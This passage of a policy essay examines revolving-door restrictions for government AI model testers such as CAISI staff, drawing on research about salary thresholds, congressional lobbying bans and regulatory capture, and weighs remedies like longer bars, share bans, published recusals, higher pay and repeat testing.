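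Monitoring looks about 100 times as effective as a longer bar, but much of that difference comes from the model's assumptions. Slightly simplified, an official chooses the amount of leniency, *l*, that gives the largest value of:

*b* × *l* − ½ × *c* × *l*²

Here *b* is how much leniency improves the official's prospects, and *c* is how much it hurts them in other ways. The official's best level of leniency is *l* = *b*/*c*, so doubling *c* halves leniency regardless of the payroll data. The model also assumes that leniency raises future pay, although a reputation for strictness might raise it instead.

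A longer bar has little effect partly because a year is a small part of a career. For someone who joins the government at 23, leaves after 15 years and retires at 65, a year is one of the 27 that remain, or less than 4 per cent. People can also avoid the bar by keeping their pay down. In the model, a two-year bar would nearly double how much they would give up to avoid it.

A fall of 0.13 per cent in the supply of staff would mean about one fewer recruit in every 800. This may understate the harm to a small, specialised body like CAISI, because the model counts people without considering their skills. The table also leaves out an effect suggested by the payroll records. Some of the best staff turn down promotions to stay below the threshold, so agencies may lose good managers even before those people leave.

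Earlier work on American states found a larger loss of expertise. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to get private jobs afterwards. States that pass these laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not have caused the whole difference.

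*How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) argues that Japanese ministries rely on the prospect of later private jobs to recruit people to poorly paid posts that end with early retirement. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue more generally that regulators who expect a good job later may accept a lower salary now. A government that closed off those jobs might therefore have to pay regulators more.

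### Congressional staff do the same

Congress has a similar bar for its senior staff, with the same weakness. Staff who earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary, a threshold that has been $130,500 since 2009, may not lobby their former offices for a year after leaving. Those who worked for the Senate may not lobby any Senate office during that year. The threshold dates from 1989, but a 2007 law made the bar much easier to enforce, partly by requiring Congress to publish the names of the people it covered.

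*Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching, 2025) examined records of all full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that salaries began to cluster below the threshold for the lobbying ban after the 2007 law. The effect was strongest among Senate and committee staff, whose contacts are worth most to lobbying firms. One senior staff member recalled a colleague who refused a raise, telling their employer, "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban".

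Moving below the salary threshold raised a person's chance of becoming a lobbyist straight after leaving by about two percentage points, compared with an average of 1.5 per cent a year. Staff who moved below it and became lobbyists also brought in more revenue in their first year than former staff whom the bar covered. Some had probably already decided to become lobbyists, so the lower salary may have been more a part of their plan than a cause of it. This makes little difference to the bar's effectiveness, because the bar was meant to restrict people who were planning to lobby.

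These findings also cast doubt on an earlier, more favourable study by Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman, which found that staff covered by the 2007 law became less likely to lobby than slightly lower-paid colleagues. If future lobbyists were moving into the lower-paid group, that gap would appear even without a fall in the total number of lobbyists.

A threshold would be even easier to avoid in AI. A CAISI manager who expected to earn $600,000 at a company could stay free to contact NIST on its behalf by turning down a $6,000 raise, a small loss by comparison.

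### Proposed changes

#### Longer bars

A longer bar on contacts would reduce the value of access, because more of a former official's colleagues would have left by the time it ended. It wouldn't stop behind-the-scenes advice, or remove an official's reason to do favours for a company that can wait for the bar to end. It would mostly deter people who expect to lobby. It would have almost no effect on a researcher who wants to go back to training models, because they have little need to contact CAISI.

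An outright two-year ban on joining frontier companies would deter the researchers whom testing bodies find hardest to recruit, because their skills would be badly out of date by the time it ended.

A bar of any length would work better if it didn't depend on salary, which people can adjust. Congress could instead apply it to anyone with certain duties, such as approving test reports. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest restrictions that tighten gradually as pay rises, so that nobody gains much by keeping their pay just below a threshold.

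#### Bans on company shares

A ban on owning shares in AI companies would remove the clearest financial conflict from people who test models or write rules. It would mainly deter former company staff from taking these jobs, especially those who can't sell their shares because the company is private or a lock-up period applies. A government could still hire them by giving them a fixed time to sell and keeping them away from decisions about the company until they do. That might leave them with very little to do if the company was one of the few they were hired to test.

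Such a ban would not cover shares that an official hopes to receive later. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) treats the prospect of these shares as a financial option. The option is worth *αV* − *K* if that is positive and nothing otherwise, where *V* is the company's value, *α* is the fraction the official would receive, and *K* is what they earn in government.

As an invented example, suppose an official earns $200,000 and expects to receive one millionth of a company worth $500 billion, or $500,000, by joining it. Leaving government would be worth an extra $300,000. If the company doubled in value, this would rise to $800,000. If it lost four-fifths of its value, the official would stay in government on the same salary and lose only the extra $300,000. With $500,000 to gain and $300,000 to lose, the official has a reason to favour decisions that make the company riskier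 as well as more valuable. The model is theoretical, and there is no evidence that AI officials think this way. A government could weaken the incentive by barring former officials from accepting shares in companies they had overseen, but companies could offer more cash instead.

#### Published recusals

Publishing recusals would help outsiders check whether an official was staying out of the right decisions. The OpenAI Foundation, not the government, told the public about Paul Christiano's recusal. Publication would also show when a recusal ruled out so much of an official's work that someone else should have the job. It wouldn't change anyone's financial interests, but it takes little effort and would probably deter few people from government jobs, except those who strongly value their privacy.

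#### Higher public pay

Higher salaries would make it easier to recruit and keep testers, but would do less to reduce the temptation of a company job. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a harsh report lowers an official's chance of a $600,000 job from 10 to 8 per cent. If the official earns $200,000 in government, the report costs them $8,000 a year in expected pay. Raising the government salary to $300,000 would cut that loss to $6,000. If the company job paid $2.2 million, the same raise would only cut the loss from $40,000 to $38,000.

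Giving 20 testers a raise of $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year, a fifth of CAISI's annual appropriation. If the raise increased their base pay, it would also put more of them above the threshold for the one-year bar, and some might refuse part of the raise to avoid the bar.

#### Paid cooling-off periods

The government could pay former officials while they wait to take a company job. The wait would let information about unreleased models and planned tests go out of date, and the payment would help people without savings cover their bills. Six months on a $200,000 salary would cost $100,000 per person. Someone with a $600,000 offer would still lose $200,000 over those six months, so the wait would remain a deterrent, though a smaller one. The money should come from the government, because a company that paid people to wait would in effect already be their employer.

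#### Checking the work

None of these changes would catch a favour that an official had already done. A testing body could ask a second team to repeat a sample of its tests, including some that found nothing wrong, and record any disagreement about the severity of a flaw. This would be closer to the monitoring in Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model. It would help without anyone having to work out whether a mild report came from hopes of a job, loyalty to a former employer or an ordinary mistake. CAISI would need enough skilled testers to do some of the work twice.
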